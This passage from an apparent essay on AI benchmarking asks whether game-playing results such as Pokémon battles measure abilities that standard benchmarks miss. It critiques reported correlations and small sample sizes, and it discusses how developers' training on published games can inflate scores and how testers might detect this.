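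This is the more useful view for many purposes. An employer cares whether an agent can do the accounts, answer customers and fix the website, and a model that learned all of these from the internet is good enough. But if someone publishes the list of tasks, developers can prepare for each one, and the total score then measures their preparation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of ways to judge claims about AGI, finds that a definition based on performance can be so loose that existing systems already pass, while one based on efficient learning can end up measuring aptitude for a particular kind of puzzle.

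Adding more games doesn't necessarily add breadth. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) cites earlier work that used five Atari games to estimate an agent's median score on all 57 in a standard collection. If five games can stand in for the rest, testing an agent on the other 52 adds much less evidence of breadth than 52 unrelated games would.

A tester can combine the two views by using several unfamiliar games that have little in common, so that the agent must learn each one and can't rely on a single talent. GPT-6 Astra probably has the best record across different games so far. It won NetHack, finished Portal and, with one particular harness, reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. But it used a different harness for each, and two of those games are famous. It also wins far less often than the best people at the hardest setting of the new Slay the Spire. These results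 are good evidence of broad ability at games, but weaker evidence that the model learns all of them as efficiently as people do.

### A missing ability or a quirk of the game

If playing Pokémon draws on the same general ability as other tests, models that do well on those tests should also do well in Pokémon battles. Karten and colleagues checked this using BenchPress, a table of 83 models' scores on 49 standard benchmarks. The scores are so closely correlated that two numbers per model, called factors, explain 91% of the variation between models. In a later, larger version of the table, Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that the first factor tracks general capability, while the second separates coding and long-document tasks from competition mathematics and web research.

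Karten and colleagues also had battle scores for sixteen models, which estimate the chance of beating a random opponent. The highest correlation between these scores and any standard benchmark was 0.77, and the average, ignoring signs, was 0.45. The two factors explained only 27% of the variation in battle scores. Karten and colleagues conclude that battling measures abilities, such as strategic reasoning against an opponent when some information is hidden, that are "nearly orthogonal" (almost unrelated) to the standard tests.

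"Nearly orthogonal" is too strong for an average correlation of 0.45. The estimates are also very uncertain. With sixteen models, two factors unrelated to Pokémon would explain about 13% of the variation by chance, and the true figure behind the measured 27% could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 60%. Comparing 27% with 91% also exaggerates the difference, because the factors come from the standard benchmarks and are bound to fit them better than a new test. A fairer comparison would leave out one standard benchmark at a time and measure how well factors from the others explain it.

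Some of the battle scores may be unreliable because they come from few games. Dividing the total cost that Karten and colleagues list for each model by its cost per game suggests that MiniMax M2.5 played about 11 games and Kimi K2.5 about 18, while Claude Opus 4.6 played more than 200. A win rate near 50% over 11 games has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Random error that large lowers a test's correlation with other measures, regardless of what the test measures.

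The models also seem to have played very differently. Qwen3.5 Plus averaged 8 tokens per turn and MiniMax M2.5 about 6,200. Unless the counts leave out hidden reasoning, some models chose their actions with almost no reasoning. Companies usually report benchmark scores from settings that allow long reasoning, so the correlation may compare a model's scores with long reasoning to its battle performance with very little. But writing more didn't reliably help. Among the 14 models with listed token counts, the rank correlation between output length and battle performance is only about 0.15, and the top model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote 54 tokens per turn.

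Unequal preparation could also produce a weak correlation. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) compared how 24 benchmarks ranked 61 models, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average tau was 0.51, and it rose to 0.74 when every model received the same training for each benchmark before testing.

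The change was largest for benchmarks that had looked unusual. For MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.73. The models had mostly differed in how familiar they were with the task, but someone who saw only the first figure might have thought that MRPC measured a rare ability.

The same experiment is possible for Pokémon, since Karten and colleagues have released more than four million reconstructed human games. Researchers could train a dozen open models on the same sample and see whether their battle rankings move closer to their rankings on standard benchmarks. If they do, the weak correlation came largely from unequal preparation. If they don't, the next step is to test the same models on poker or another game with hidden information, where an ability that standard benchmarks miss should also help but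 a quirk of Pokémon shouldn't.

The figures are a reason to study battling further, but they don't yet prove that an ability is missing. They cover only battles, so they can't show whether the skills needed for a long adventure, such as exploring and keeping notes, are separate from what standard benchmarks measure.

### When developers train on the games

As soon as Claude's stream became popular, commenters on Bradshaw's post noticed that a game at which AI is "lousy but not hopeless" is ideal for training. The game shows whether the agent has made progress, so a developer can run it thousands of times without paying anyone to grade the results.

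People in the *Culture War Roundup* thread argued about whether such training would disqualify a win. One said that an AI that needs special training to play Pokémon has failed the test, because the G in AGI stands for "general". Another asked whether school and university make people less general. The second commenter is right that training doesn't make an agent less capable. But if an agent has trained on Pokémon, its success at the game isn't evidence that it can cope without training, just as a pupil's answer to a question from last week's lesson doesn't show how they would handle a new one.

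Training on one game may not carry over very far. Hamburg PokéRunners, who came second in the PokéAgent race, used several small networks trained with reinforcement learning for the route to the first gym. Reusing what they had trained mostly helped with very basic navigation. Training might carry over more in a large language model.

Practice on generated tasks can also raise scores on hidden test tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a model with only four billion parameters won the foundation's 2025 contest. It scored 24% on hidden puzzles after its developers trained it on generated ones and let it keep training during the test.

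A more ambitious developer could train on many different games. One commenter on Bradshaw's post imagined a program that produces endless worlds with obstacles, objects to carry and characters to talk to. Another observed that training on mathematics had incidentally taught models to check their own work. Similarly, an agent that practises in ten thousand different worlds might learn to keep accurate notes and abandon failing plans, which would help with almost any long task. Or it might learn only how generated worlds usually work. Either kind of learning could help in another generated world, so telling them apart requires a long task outside games, such as repairing a large piece of software.

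A game tester with access to the weights of an older and a newer model could also train both on the same few games, then compare them on another. Wang and Heckel used a similar method with mathematics problems. Models with extra reasoning training at first beat the model they came from by about 27 percentage points on average, but most of the gap disappeared after all of them had the same practice on the test format. Those that had learned from the answers of a much stronger model kept a clear lead, so their training had improved them in a way that practice didn't erase.

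With hosted models, the tester usually can't do this, but can compare how much models improve on different games. If a company's new model improves much more on Pokémon than on private games of other kinds, while rival models improve about equally on both, the company has probably trained it on Pokémon or something very similar.
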